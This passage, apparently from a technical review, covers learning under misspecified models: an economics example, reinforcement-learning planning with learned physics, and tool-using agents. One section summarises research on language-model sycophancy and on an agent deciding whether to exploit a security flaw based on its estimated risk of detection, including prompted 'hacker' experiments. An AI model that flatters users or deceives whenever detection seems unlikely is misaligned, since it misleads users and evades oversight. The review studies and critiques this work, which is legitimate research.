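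A higher penalty for mistakes makes his decision worse. If the penalty per unit of misplaced freedom is 0.5 instead of 0.8, he settles at an estimate of −2 and loses 1. At 0.9 he settles at −10 and loses 9. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this result and also find that underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who believes his ability is −1 overrates the team and gives it too much freedom, but the resulting drop in output corrects some of his optimism. With a penalty of 0.8, he settles at an estimate of 0.56 and loses 0.44.

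Experience can't correct the manager, since his final forecasts are right on average. Heidhues and colleagues show that his belief would even pass a test comparing the noise he thinks he has observed with the true distribution of noise. Planning ahead may not help either, because under stronger assumptions about output, an agent that does so converges to the same belief as one that considers only the current period. Fixing the error would require changing the manager's belief about his own ability, which he never revises. If both output and the best choice depend only on the total ability of manager and team, however, his two errors cancel, so he learns the total correctly and chooses well.

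Ran Spiegler asked a related question in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* (2020). His agents have a possibly wrong diagram of which variables cause which, and they fit it to unlimited data. He proved that their forecasts are right on average, whatever the true distribution, exactly when the diagram directly links every pair of variables that it shows as causes of a third.

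Suppose a plant has two safety systems. Each fails on 10% of days, both fail on 5% of days, and an accident happens whenever both fail. An operator whose diagram shows the systems as unconnected causes of accidents will multiply the two failure rates and forecast accidents on 1% of days. This operator is systematically fooled, although counting accidents would reveal the error. The central bank's line has only one cause, inflation, so it passes Spiegler's test, and the bank's average forecasts are correct. The test concerns forecasts of what the agent will observe, but the bank is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

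### Sycophancy and deception in language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Esponda and Pouzo's theory to explain why language models keep showing faults that developers try to train away, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards each answer based on people's ratings or a reward model fitted to them.

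In the paper's account, a language model chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting the user. It believes that agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't believe that both usually pay, or that neither does. If agreeing really pays with probability *s*, correcting with probability *h*, and the model agrees a fraction *f* of the time, the least-wrong hypothesis is

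θ = *fs* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*),

and the model prefers to agree when θ is above one half. The long-run result depends on the two true probabilities:

| Agreeing really pays | Correcting really pays | What a model that always agrees believes correcting pays | What a model that always corrects believes agreeing pays | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 70% | Agrees |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 20% | Corrects |
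| 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% | Keeps whichever habit it has |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | Switches back and forth |

With accurate forecasts, the model would correct users in every row but the first, but with the misspecified ones it is guaranteed to do so only in the second. In the third row, a model that always agrees is in a self-confirming equilibrium, and a little experimentation isn't enough to change its behavior. If it corrects users 10% of the time, θ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so agreeing still looks better, even though its corrections are rewarded 80% of the time. It would have to correct users more than a quarter of the time before correcting them looked better.

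The last row has no equilibrium in which the model always does the same thing, so Xu and colleagues use a broader concept from Esponda and Pouzo, Berk-Nash rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set of actions in which each is optimal under some belief that is least wrong for data from some mixture of actions in the set. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under certain conditions on how the agent learns, any action it keeps returning to is rationalizable. Xu and colleagues propose calling an AI system safe only if all its rationalizable actions are safe.

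These results depend heavily on the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. Without it, 50% would have no special significance, and a model that could represent the two rates separately would learn from occasional corrections that correcting gets better results. Xu and colleagues present the assumption as a representative simplification and don't measure whether it holds for language models. They apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a truthful answer.

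In their account of deception, by contrast, an agent can report honestly for a sure payoff of 10, or exploit a security flaw for 100 if it escapes detection and −100 if it doesn't. Exploiting has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 45%. The agent's estimate of that chance is limited to a certain range, and after enough experience it settles on the value in that range closest to the truth.

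Suppose the true risk is above 45%. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent exploits forever, however often it gets caught. If the whole range is above 45%, it never exploits. If the range includes values on both sides, the agent stops exploiting once it has learned the risk. But honest reporting produces no evidence about the risk, so an optimistic belief can persist until the agent acts on it.

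### Experiments with prompts and claims about training

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on six language models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without training any of them. At each of 50 steps, the prompt included the model's last ten choices and their rewards. The researchers treated this history as the model's belief, citing theoretical work in which learning from examples in a prompt resembles Bayesian inference.

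In the sycophancy experiment, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the history for what had earned rewards. They varied the probabilities of reward for correcting and for agreeing over a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs at each point. When only one response was usually rewarded, the models mostly chose it. When both were, the results varied widely between runs. When neither was, the models switched responses most often.

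The theory predicts this pattern, but so does the much simpler rule of repeating a choice that earned a reward and changing one that didn't. An agent following this rule switches 80% of the time if both choices earn a reward 20% of the time, and 20% of the time if both earn one 80% of the time. In the second case it also often repeats the same choice many times in a row, so its last ten choices can differ a lot between runs of the experiment. The rule doesn't involve any belief that the two probabilities add up to one. The experiment therefore shows that these models respond to recent rewards in roughly the predicted way, but it is weak evidence for the proposed reason.

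The deception experiment is harder to interpret because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that it was a hacker, that the risk of being caught was under 10%, and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited nearly 100% of the time, even as the true risk approached certainty. They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was over 90% and that safety was its highest priority. It almost never exploited, even at zero risk. They told a third agent to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop even when the risk was above 45%.

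The first two results show that the models followed their instructions. The pessimistic prompt also gave the agent a different goal, so its caution may not have come from its belief about risk at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewards alone can't make an agent reliably safe and that its prior beliefs determine whether it is safe. That conclusion is about the effects of training, and an agent that ignores evidence because it was ordered to shows little about whether training produces agents that do so without being told.

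Training may also avoid the sycophancy trap. The usual algorithms make answers more likely if they scored better than the model's other answers, and they don't require the model to forecast how an answer it didn't give would have scored. If agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time and correcting 80%, such an update favours correcting on average, even for a model that now agrees 90% of the time. Learning would be slow if the model hardly ever corrected anyone, since there would be few corrections to reward. A direct test would train copies of one model with these reward rates, starting some from a habit of agreeing and others from a habit of correcting. The theory predicts that the two groups would continue to behave differently.

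Xu and colleagues propose that developers design an agent's beliefs as well as its rewards, so that the agent can't form beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest a separate risk-assessment module that can't output a probability of failure below a fixed floor. They also suggest adding many examples of failure and caution to the training data, or finding and disabling the network circuits that represent the risk of detection. The paper doesn't test any of these proposals.

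The proposal would deliberately use a false belief. An agent that always overestimates the risk of getting caught has no reason to deceive anyone, and its honest behaviour never produces evidence against the belief. But a floor on its risk estimates would also make its forecasts miscalibrated wherever the real risk is low, including for harmless actions. The floor would also have to depend on the payoffs. With those in the experiment, a floor of 50% is enough to keep the agent honest, because exploiting is worthwhile only when the risk is below 45%. If the reward for a successful exploit were 1,000 instead of 100, exploiting would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%, and an agent that believed the risk was 50% would exploit.

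## A simulated robot that plans with learned physics

The central bank collected nearly all its data under one policy, whereas a learning robot keeps changing what it does, so experience tests many more of its forecasts. But each new plan can also lead it into situations it has no data on. Researchers often study this problem with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot with a front leg and a back leg. Its state is 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. At each step of a hundredth of a second, a controller sets the torque of six motors. The aim is to run forward as fast as possible.

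Many algorithms learn such tasks by trial and error, without a world model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which learns a model of the robot's physics and plans with it. On HalfCheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, one of the best algorithms that don't use a model.

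### The planning loop

PETS begins with data from one trial of random actions, then repeats these steps:

1. It trains five neural networks, each on a different random resample of the data so far. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a normal distribution for the change in every state variable.
2. From the robot's current state, the planner draws many possible sequences of future actions.
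3. For each sequence, the planner simulates 20 copies of the robot. At every step it draws each copy's next state from the forecast of one of the networks. The sequence's score is the average total reward of the copies.
4. The planner draws new sequences that resemble the highest-scoring ones, scores those, and repeats this a few times.
5. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes its actual new state and plans again from there.

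After each trial, PETS adds the new data to the old and retrains the networks.

The width of a network's distribution represents randomness in the movements themselves. Disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data, since they tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ elsewhere. In Chua and colleagues' tests, planners that used both kinds of uncertainty did best on every task but the simplest. A single network that gave only point forecasts did worst.

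But a network can output any width far from the data, because training doesn't constrain it there. Chua and colleagues saw the width occasionally shrink to zero or grow towards infinity. They limited it to the range found in the training data, which rules out extreme values but doesn't make the remaining ones correct.

### How errors compound

Replanning keeps the robot from following a bad forecast for long, but the robot still chooses each action using forecasts for the whole sequence. To look more than one step ahead, the planner has to feed each forecast back into the model, so an error at one step gives the next forecast the wrong starting point.

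The standard bound on the resulting error is called the simulation lemma. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, the planner knows how states translate into rewards, and the model never puts more than a share δ of its probability on the wrong next states. After *t* steps, at most *t*δ of the forecast is wrong, so the expected reward for that step is off by at most *t*δ. Planners usually give a reward *t* steps ahead a weight of γ^*t*, with γ slightly below 1, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. Adding up the weighted errors gives

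value error ≤ Σ*t* γ^*t* · *t*δ = γδ / (1 − γ)².

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon adds more steps and the later steps have larger errors. It is 90δ for an effective horizon of 10 steps (γ = 0.9) and 9,900δ for 100 steps (γ = 0.99).

The bound can exceed the largest possible value, since it lets the wrong share of the forecast grow past 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this by observing that at least (1 − δ)^*t* of the forecast is still right after *t* steps. Their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), again with known rewards:

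| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Probability misplaced per step (δ) | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 5% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 5% | 495 | 83 |

Errors this large are possible. Suppose a robot can run forever and earn 1 per step, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of falling and never getting up. With a horizon of 100 steps, the value of running is 50 under the model instead of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from training models differently rather than from better analysis.

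The standard bound, as a share of the largest possible value, grows only in proportion to the horizon, from 9% to 99% in the rows where δ is 1%. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this growth linear and says it is generally the best one can hope for. It suggests that learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors because they already make the wrong kind of error in a single step. Many models produce states that could never occur, which a model with a small δ would rarely do.

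The bound in terms of δ is almost uninformative for HalfCheetah. The simulated physics has no randomness, so a model whose single forecast is off by a millimetre has put all its probability on a wrong state. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the bound for deterministic systems that measures errors by distance. It requires each step to multiply a small difference between two states by less than 1/γ, which is about 1.01 for a horizon of 100 steps. This is demanding for a robot whose feet keep hitting the ground. If each step enlarged the existing error by 10% and added a new error of 1 mm, the total would be 16 mm after 10 steps. It would in theory reach 138 metres after 100 steps, though the forecast would be useless long before then.

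### Plans that exploit the model

These bounds apply to any given plan, but the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. It also compares many more options than a decision analyst does. In one of Chua and colleagues' tests, the planner scored 2,500 sequences for each decision. If the sequences were all equally good and the errors in their predicted rewards were independent and normally distributed, the model would overestimate the chosen sequence's reward by about 3.5 standard deviations on average.

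Similar sequences have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller. But the planner also draws each new batch of sequences near the highest-scoring ones from the previous batch, so the search moves towards sequences that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation. If the learned physics wrongly predicts that the robot can slide quickly on its back, a thorough search will probably find that plan, and a better search algorithm will find it sooner.

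When the robot tries the plan, the slide turns out to be slow. The result is added to the training data, and once the model is retrained, the search no longer picks that plan. The next search may pick a plan that relies on a different error in the model and fail in another trial. A robot that learns from a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this correction.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

Malik and colleagues' 2019 method corrects the model's probabilities using data that the model hasn't seen. After each trial, the algorithm goes through these steps:

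1. It splits the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set, and fits the model to the training set.
2. For each transition in the calibration set, it finds the percentile of the model's forecast at which the actual outcome fell.
3. It counts how often outcomes fell at or below each percentile. With a calibrated model, 10% of them would fall at or below the 10th percentile, 20% at or below the 20th, and so on.
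4. It fits a curve R that converts the model's stated probabilities into these observed frequencies.
5. It applies R to every forecast the planner uses.

Suppose 25% of the outcomes fall below the model's 10th percentile and 25% fall above its 90th. Then R maps 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.9 to 0.75, and the range between those two percentiles, which should hold 80% of outcomes, holds only 50%. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 1.9 times the model's predicted standard deviation.

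Suppose a fast stride tips the robot over if its body angle exceeds the forecast by more than two of the original model's standard deviations. The original model gives this a probability of 2%, and the corrected model 15%. A fast stride earns a reward of 10, a safe slow stride earns 5, and tipping over brings a penalty of 100. With the original model, the planner values the fast stride at 10 − 2 = 8 and chooses it. With the corrected model, it values the fast stride at 10 − 15 = −5 and chooses the slow one.

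On HalfCheetah, Malik and colleagues used a version of PETS that combines the five networks' forecasts into one normal distribution at every step. They added a correction curve for each state variable. The corrected planner came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, and they report that it used 50% fewer samples than the previous leading approach. It did at least as well as the uncorrected version on two other simulated tasks. In one of these, the correction made the forecasts both more accurate and better calibrated, so better calibration alone may not explain the faster learning.

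They also tested the method on ordering perishable goods, using sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The planner looked five days ahead and lost one point for each unit that spoiled or was out of stock when customers wanted it:

| | Spoiled | Out of stock | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Recalibrated forecasts | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
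| Stocking 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

The planner ordered too little when it used the original forecasts. Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% according to these figures, though the paper's text gives 14%.

A third set of experiments used an algorithm that chooses the action whose reward could plausibly be highest, assuming that rewards depend linearly on the information it has. On artificial data that fit this assumption, recalibration made no difference. On four real datasets, which did not fit it, recalibration raised the average reward. The largest gain was from 208 to 604, about half of the possible 1,200. Recalibration made the stated uncertainty more realistic, but the model was still linear. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that uncalibrated forecasts may work well if they rank the actions correctly.

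### What the correction can't reach

The calibration set contains only states that the robot visited under its earlier policies. Malik and colleagues' guarantee of correct expected values holds only if the model is calibrated on the states that the new plan visits, which may be different.

Suppose the model gives every fast stride a 90% chance of success. In the calibration set, nine strides out of ten start from an upright posture and succeed 95% of the time, while the rest start from a leaning posture and succeed 45% of the time. The overall success rate is 90%, so the forecasts are calibrated and R leaves them unchanged. The planner then chooses to lean forward before every stride because doing so increases speed. The model still forecasts a 90% chance of success, but only 45% of these strides succeed. The next round of data will include these failures, but only after the robot has fallen.

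Correcting one-step forecasts also doesn't ensure that forecasts over many steps are calibrated. Suppose a forecast of the robot's position has a typical error of 1 mm per step. After 100 steps, the typical error is 10 mm if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 100 mm if the model makes the same error every time. The one-step forecasts can be equally well calibrated in both cases. The version of PETS that Malik and colleagues corrected draws a new error at each step, so it treats the errors as independent. Another version assigns each simulated copy of the robot to one network for the whole sequence, so lasting differences between the networks add up over the steps.

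### Shorter forecasts

The planner can limit compounding error by planning fewer steps ahead. Cutting the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 lowers the standard bound from 9,900δ to 90δ. But ten steps on HalfCheetah last only a tenth of a second, so a stride that will tip the robot over half a second later looks safe.

Chua and colleagues found that planning horizons could be too short or too long, but that PETS coped fairly well with long ones. After many steps, the simulated copies of the robot are so spread out that distant rewards look much the same for every action sequence and have little effect on which one is chosen. This protection fails when the model is overconfident, because the copies stay too close together.

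The MBPO algorithm, from 2019, also uses short forecasts, but as part of the training data for a policy. Each forecast starts from a state the robot has actually visited. These states can come from any point in a long run, so the policy can learn about the whole run without long forecasts. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that such studies keep forecasts to fewer than about ten steps because of the quadratic bound. The policy then has to rely on a learned estimate of everything that happens after the forecast ends, and that estimate also has errors.

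*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed forecasting several steps ahead from the current state and the planned actions, without feeding forecasts back into the model. This keeps errors from compounding, but the model has to learn a separate and harder prediction for each number of steps.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another repair is to make the planner avoid sequences whose results it can't predict. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, changed the score that PETS gives each sequence to

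score = total predicted reward − βω.

Here ω measures how much the simulated copies' states differ, relative to the usual difference at that number of steps ahead, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty was tested on Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, after all data in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side had been removed. With the penalty, the planner spent less time in the region it had no data on, although nothing marked that region as forbidden. It also earned less reward.

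Penalties for uncertainty matter most for robots that can't try out their plans while learning. Two algorithms from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train a policy on fixed recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the imagined rewards, while MOReL ends an imagined sequence with a large penalty when the networks' predictions differ too much.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, warns that a shorter horizon or a larger penalty is not always safer. A short horizon can miss delayed dangers, and too large a penalty can keep the robot from trying actions that would give it the data to reduce its uncertainty.

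### Optimistic exploration

Optimistic exploration instead treats uncertainty about an action as a reason to try it. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) shows why a robot may need this, using a pendulum that has to swing up from its lowest position. The pendulum earns a reward only near the top, and every movement carries a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a planner that averages over its uncertainty expects the swing to lose more in penalties than it gains in reward, so it leaves the pendulum hanging. Because it never tries the swing, it never collects the data that could correct that expectation.

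The H-UCRL algorithm gives each one-step forecast a range of plausible outcomes. The planner chooses the robot's actions together with the most favorable outcomes within these ranges. If the best plausible result is good enough, the robot attempts the plan. The attempt either succeeds or produces data that narrow the ranges.

H-UCRL was the only method tested that reliably swung the pendulum up when the penalty for movement was highest. On HalfCheetah, it learned faster than the averaging planner at every penalty level, including zero, in experiments with five random seeds. On two robot-arm tasks with smoother rewards, it did no better than the other methods. All the tests were run in simulation, where failed attempts can't damage hardware.

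Curi and colleagues also prove a bound on total regret over repeated trials, but the proof requires a strong form of calibration. With high probability, the true outcome must lie within the model's range for every state and action at once. If the range for a good action is too narrow and too low, even an optimistic planner may never try that action.

The assumption covers only one-step forecasts, and Curi and colleagues suggest that recalibration can make neural networks satisfy it. But recalibration on held-out data makes the ranges correct on average over the states in those data. It can't show that they are correct in states the robot has never visited, which optimistic planning seeks out. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) still relies on this assumption, and says that without it the model's uncertainty does not provably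 guide exploration.

The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a trial. If it doubles with each step, it is about a thousand for a 10-step trial and about 10³⁰ for a 100-step trial. The theorem can show that performance eventually approaches the best possible, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes on a task like HalfCheetah.

### Long horizons since 2025

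Recent algorithms often limit or discount long forecasts according to the model's uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the fixed limit on the length of imagined sequences and ends a sequence only when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. It sets the threshold no higher than the model's greatest uncertainty on its training data. *ELVIS* (2026) keeps a fixed horizon but gives distant imagined rewards less weight when its estimates of future value are uncertain.

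Both methods allow long forecasts where the model is reliable and shorter ones elsewhere, which seems better than one limit for all situations. But they depend on an uncertainty estimate that rises when the forecasts get worse.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested such an estimate in published software for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The software, RWM-U, uses five predictors and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement from the imagined rewards. Singh compared this disagreement with the actual errors on ten 20-second recordings. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, errors were usually larger where the predictors disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement was a better guide to the errors than assuming that later forecasts are worse.

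The disagreement was much too small, though. If it had matched the size of the errors and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of outcomes would have fallen within one standard deviation of the forecast, but only 4.6% did. Under the same assumption of normal errors, that standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

A large part of the problem is that the software averages the five forecasts after each step and gives every predictor that average as its next input, which erases the differences between them. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecast, 33% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation. The standard deviation was still too small, partly because the five predictors share most of one network and so tend to make the same mistakes. Even one step ahead, errors were larger than the predictors' disagreement implied.

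Singh also multiplied the disagreement by a separate factor for each forecast length, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation back to about 68%, but large errors were still more common than the corrected estimate implied.

RWM-U's developers don't claim that the disagreement is calibrated, and a penalty can work without calibration. If the disagreement were always too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight would make up for it. But here the shortfall grows with the number of steps, so a weight that suits early steps is too small for later ones. For the same reason, a rule that ends imagined rollouts at a fixed level of disagreement may end them too late.

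The model behind RWM-U learns by forecasting several steps from its own output, instead of always starting from the recorded state. Singh tested this on ten recordings kept out of training. It reduced the error over 368 steps by a factor of 5.9 and helped on all ten recordings. At that distance, the model trained only on single steps did worse than always predicting the average state, even though it seemed slightly more accurate than the multi-step model one step ahead. Choosing a model by its one-step accuracy could therefore result in a worse model for long plans.

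The study covers one robot with one way of walking, and Singh did not train a policy with any of the models. It therefore does not show how much worse a robot would walk because of the underestimated errors, or whether ranking the errors correctly is enough.

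## Tool-using language agents that consult a learned world model

Whether errors like those in Singh's robot model lead to bad choices depends on how accurate a forecast each choice requires. Researchers have begun to study this with language agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for example to search a database or book a flight. Before calling a tool, the agent can consult a world model, which may be a second language model, to predict what the tool will return.

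### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, under review) shows that a tiny prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions. In its example, each action leads to either a good state or a bad one, and only the good state gives a reward. The first action reaches the good state 50% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. The second reaches it 49% of the time, but the model predicts 51%, so the agent wrongly chooses the second. The same error occurs if the true figure is 49.9% and the model predicts 50.1%, so no level of accuracy short of perfect guarantees the right choice.

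But the loss is also tiny, at 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Regret is at most twice the largest error in any option's value, so an agent that maximises expected value loses a lot only if some value is far off. A small error in probability can put a value far off when the stakes are high. If success were worth a million, the agent in the first case would lose 10,000. Errors also compound over a long task, as they did in the robot's plans, and a small loss adds up if the agent makes the same choice thousands of times. The average error can also be small even when the error for an untried action is large.

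Agents that follow other rules can lose a lot from even a tiny error. In another of the paper's examples, the first two of three actions give no reward and the third gives a large one, but the model predicts a tiny positive reward for the first. The agent's rule is to take the second action if the model predicts any reward for the first, and the third otherwise. It therefore takes the second and gets nothing, however small the error. The rule is artificial, but an instruction to cancel a payment if there is any chance of fraud works the same way, since a forecast probability of one in a billion is enough to cancel the payment.

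A very large forecast error can also be harmless. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a booking will go through but always gets the colour of the confirmation page wrong. The pages it predicts never occur, so it puts all its probability on wrong next states, which is the worst possible score in the simulation lemma. Yet it gives the correct value for every policy, because the colour has no effect on the reward.

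A model can also be accurate enough for one choice but not another. If its probabilities are within one percentage point of the truth, an agent can safely use it to choose between actions that succeed 25% and 75% of the time, but not between actions that succeed 25% and 25.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore judge whether a model is reliable enough for a particular comparison rather than for general use.

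### Whether the rule or the forecast failed

When an agent does badly after consulting a world model, its developers need to know whether to fix the forecast or the decision rule that uses it. Zhu and colleagues separate the two contributions by imagining the same rule with a perfect model. Any remaining shortfall from the best possible policy is due to the rule. The additional shortfall with the actual model is due to the forecast. This additional shortfall can be negative, since a wrong forecast sometimes happens to help a poor rule.

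They prove that watching the agent can't reveal the split. Suppose an agent has three tools for a task worth 100, but its rule considers only the first two and picks the first if they look equally good. The model predicts that all of them will fail, so the agent always uses the first tool, which does always fail. The third tool would always have worked. The chance that the second would have worked might be anything:

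| True success rate of the second tool | Result with a perfect model | Loss due to the rule | Loss due to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In every row, the agent uses the first tool and gets nothing, however often it repeats the task. Its forecast for that tool is perfectly accurate. The rows differ only in what an untried tool would have done, so even someone who knows the agent's rule and its whole world model can't tell which row applies. The estimate of the loss due to the rule with the smallest worst-case error is 50, which can be too high or too low by 50.

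The central bank in the earlier example had the same difficulty, since its data at 5% inflation fitted both the true theory and a false one. The remedy in both cases is to intervene. Trying the second tool repeatedly would reveal its success rate and so determine the split, but a single trial might not. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of simulated worlds, where the two worlds in each pair differed only in the result of one untried action. Attribution was right 50.25% of the time without trials of that action, which is about chance, and always right with enough trials.

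The theorem concerns what can be proved from passive records in the worst case. Developers often have other evidence, such as tests of each tool, and they can usually run the agent's decision rule in a simulator whose results they know. But a low forecast error on the agent's own past actions is no evidence that the forecast did not contribute to a failure.

### A margin for error

*Dual-Frontier* proposes that an agent act on its world model only when the predicted advantage is larger than the possible error in it. The agent has a reference action, which it would take anyway, and a candidate action suggested with the model's help. Let S be the estimated advantage of the candidate according to the model, B a bound on the model's error about that advantage, and ξ a bound on the error from estimating S with a limited number of simulated outcomes. The agent takes the candidate only if

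S − B − ξ > 0.

If both bounds hold, the true advantage is at least S − B − ξ, so the candidate is better when this margin is positive. If S is greater than ξ but the margin isn't positive, the candidate looks promising and the agent should collect more evidence. If S is no greater than ξ, the agent keeps the reference action for now. Failing the test doesn't show that the candidate is worse.

For example, suppose the model predicts that a revised database query is 0.30 more likely to succeed than the original. If B is 0.20 and ξ is 0.05, the margin is 0.05 and the agent uses the revision. If the predicted advantage were 0.15, the agent would check the revision before using it.

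The hard part is finding B. One method uses past comparisons whose true results are known:

1. A separate score predicts how large the model's error will be on each comparison.
2. For each past comparison, the developers subtract this score from the model's actual error.
3. They sort the differences and take one near the top. With 99 comparisons and a permitted failure rate of 5%, it is the 95th smallest.
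4. For a new comparison, B is its own error score plus that difference, or zero if the sum is negative.

The bound then holds at least 95% of the time if the new comparison comes from the same population as the old ones. Changing the model, the tools or the way the agent finds candidates can break this condition.

The guarantee also covers the failure rate across all comparisons, including those where the agent keeps its reference action. Zhu and colleagues point out that the rate can be much higher among the candidates the agent accepts. If the two bounds together fail on 5% of comparisons and the agent accepts 10% of candidates, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful. Similarly, the oil company's forecasts were calibrated overall but too high for the wells it chose to drill.

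Small advantages take many trials to verify, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and the agent must find out whether another is better or worse by a known amount, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The paper's lower bound is 17 trials for a difference of 10 percentage points and 1,657 for a difference of 1 point. The agent loses little by leaving the 1-point difference unresolved, unless the stakes are high or the choice will recur often.

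In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, Zhu and colleagues compared this kind of rule with accepting every candidate the model favoured. Across 11,520 requests, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. A stricter version, with a bound that holds for every possible comparison at once, sometimes rejected all candidates when there was little evidence.

### Tool-use benchmarks

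The paper also tests the rule on language agents. For each request, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, first wrote a function call. A world model called Qwen-AgentWorld then proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The researchers compared several rules for accepting the revision. They used 20% of the requests to set the error bound and tested on the rest. A request counted as a success only if the whole call was correct:

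| Agent | Benchmark | Never revises | Always follows the world model | Uses the margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL v4 | 69.12% | 22.50% | 78.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | API-Bank | 64.96% | 66.73% | 98.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NexusRaven | 56.29% | 63.21% | 98.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL v4 | 76.38% | 21.88% | 79.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | API-Bank | 71.26% | 67.52% | 98.92% |
| Qwen3-8B | NexusRaven | 74.21% | 62.58% | 97.80% |

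Always following the world model badly hurt performance on BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. It raised Llama's score by about 2 points on API-Bank and 7 on NexusRaven, but lowered Qwen's on both, even though Qwen did better than Llama without the world model. This makes sense because an agent that is usually right has more correct calls for a bad revision to spoil. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, since Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the revisions as well as the forecasts.

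These figures, which show the margin rule doing best everywhere, conflict with the paper's figures for how often each rule accepted a revision. All the rules chose between the same original call and the same revision. For Llama on BFCL v4, only 22.50% of the revisions were correct, so accepting revisions can add at most 22.50 points to the success rate. The margin rule accepted 55.62% of revisions and kept the original call on the other 44.38% of requests, which can add at most 44.38 points. The success rate therefore can't be above 66.88%, yet the paper reports 78.12%. This limit is below even the 69.12% that Llama scored without the world model. For Qwen, the limit is 68.26% and the reported figure is 79.38%.

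A simpler rule that accepts revisions when the world model is confident has the same problem. It accepted 99.5% of the revisions for Llama on BFCL v4, so its success rate should be within half a point of the 22.50% reported for always following the model. The reported rate is 35.12%, 12.6 points higher. Either some of the figures are wrong or the rules didn't all use the same revisions. Until this is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence for how much the margin rule helps, and the size of the fall from always following the model is also uncertain. The proofs and the simulated worlds don't depend on these results.

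### The gap between prediction and planning

A margin protects the agent from a world model's errors, but developers can also train the model to make fewer errors that affect the agent's choices. World models usually learn to predict what followed the actions in their training data, but a planner uses them to compare actions, most of which aren't in that data. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the prediction–planning gap.

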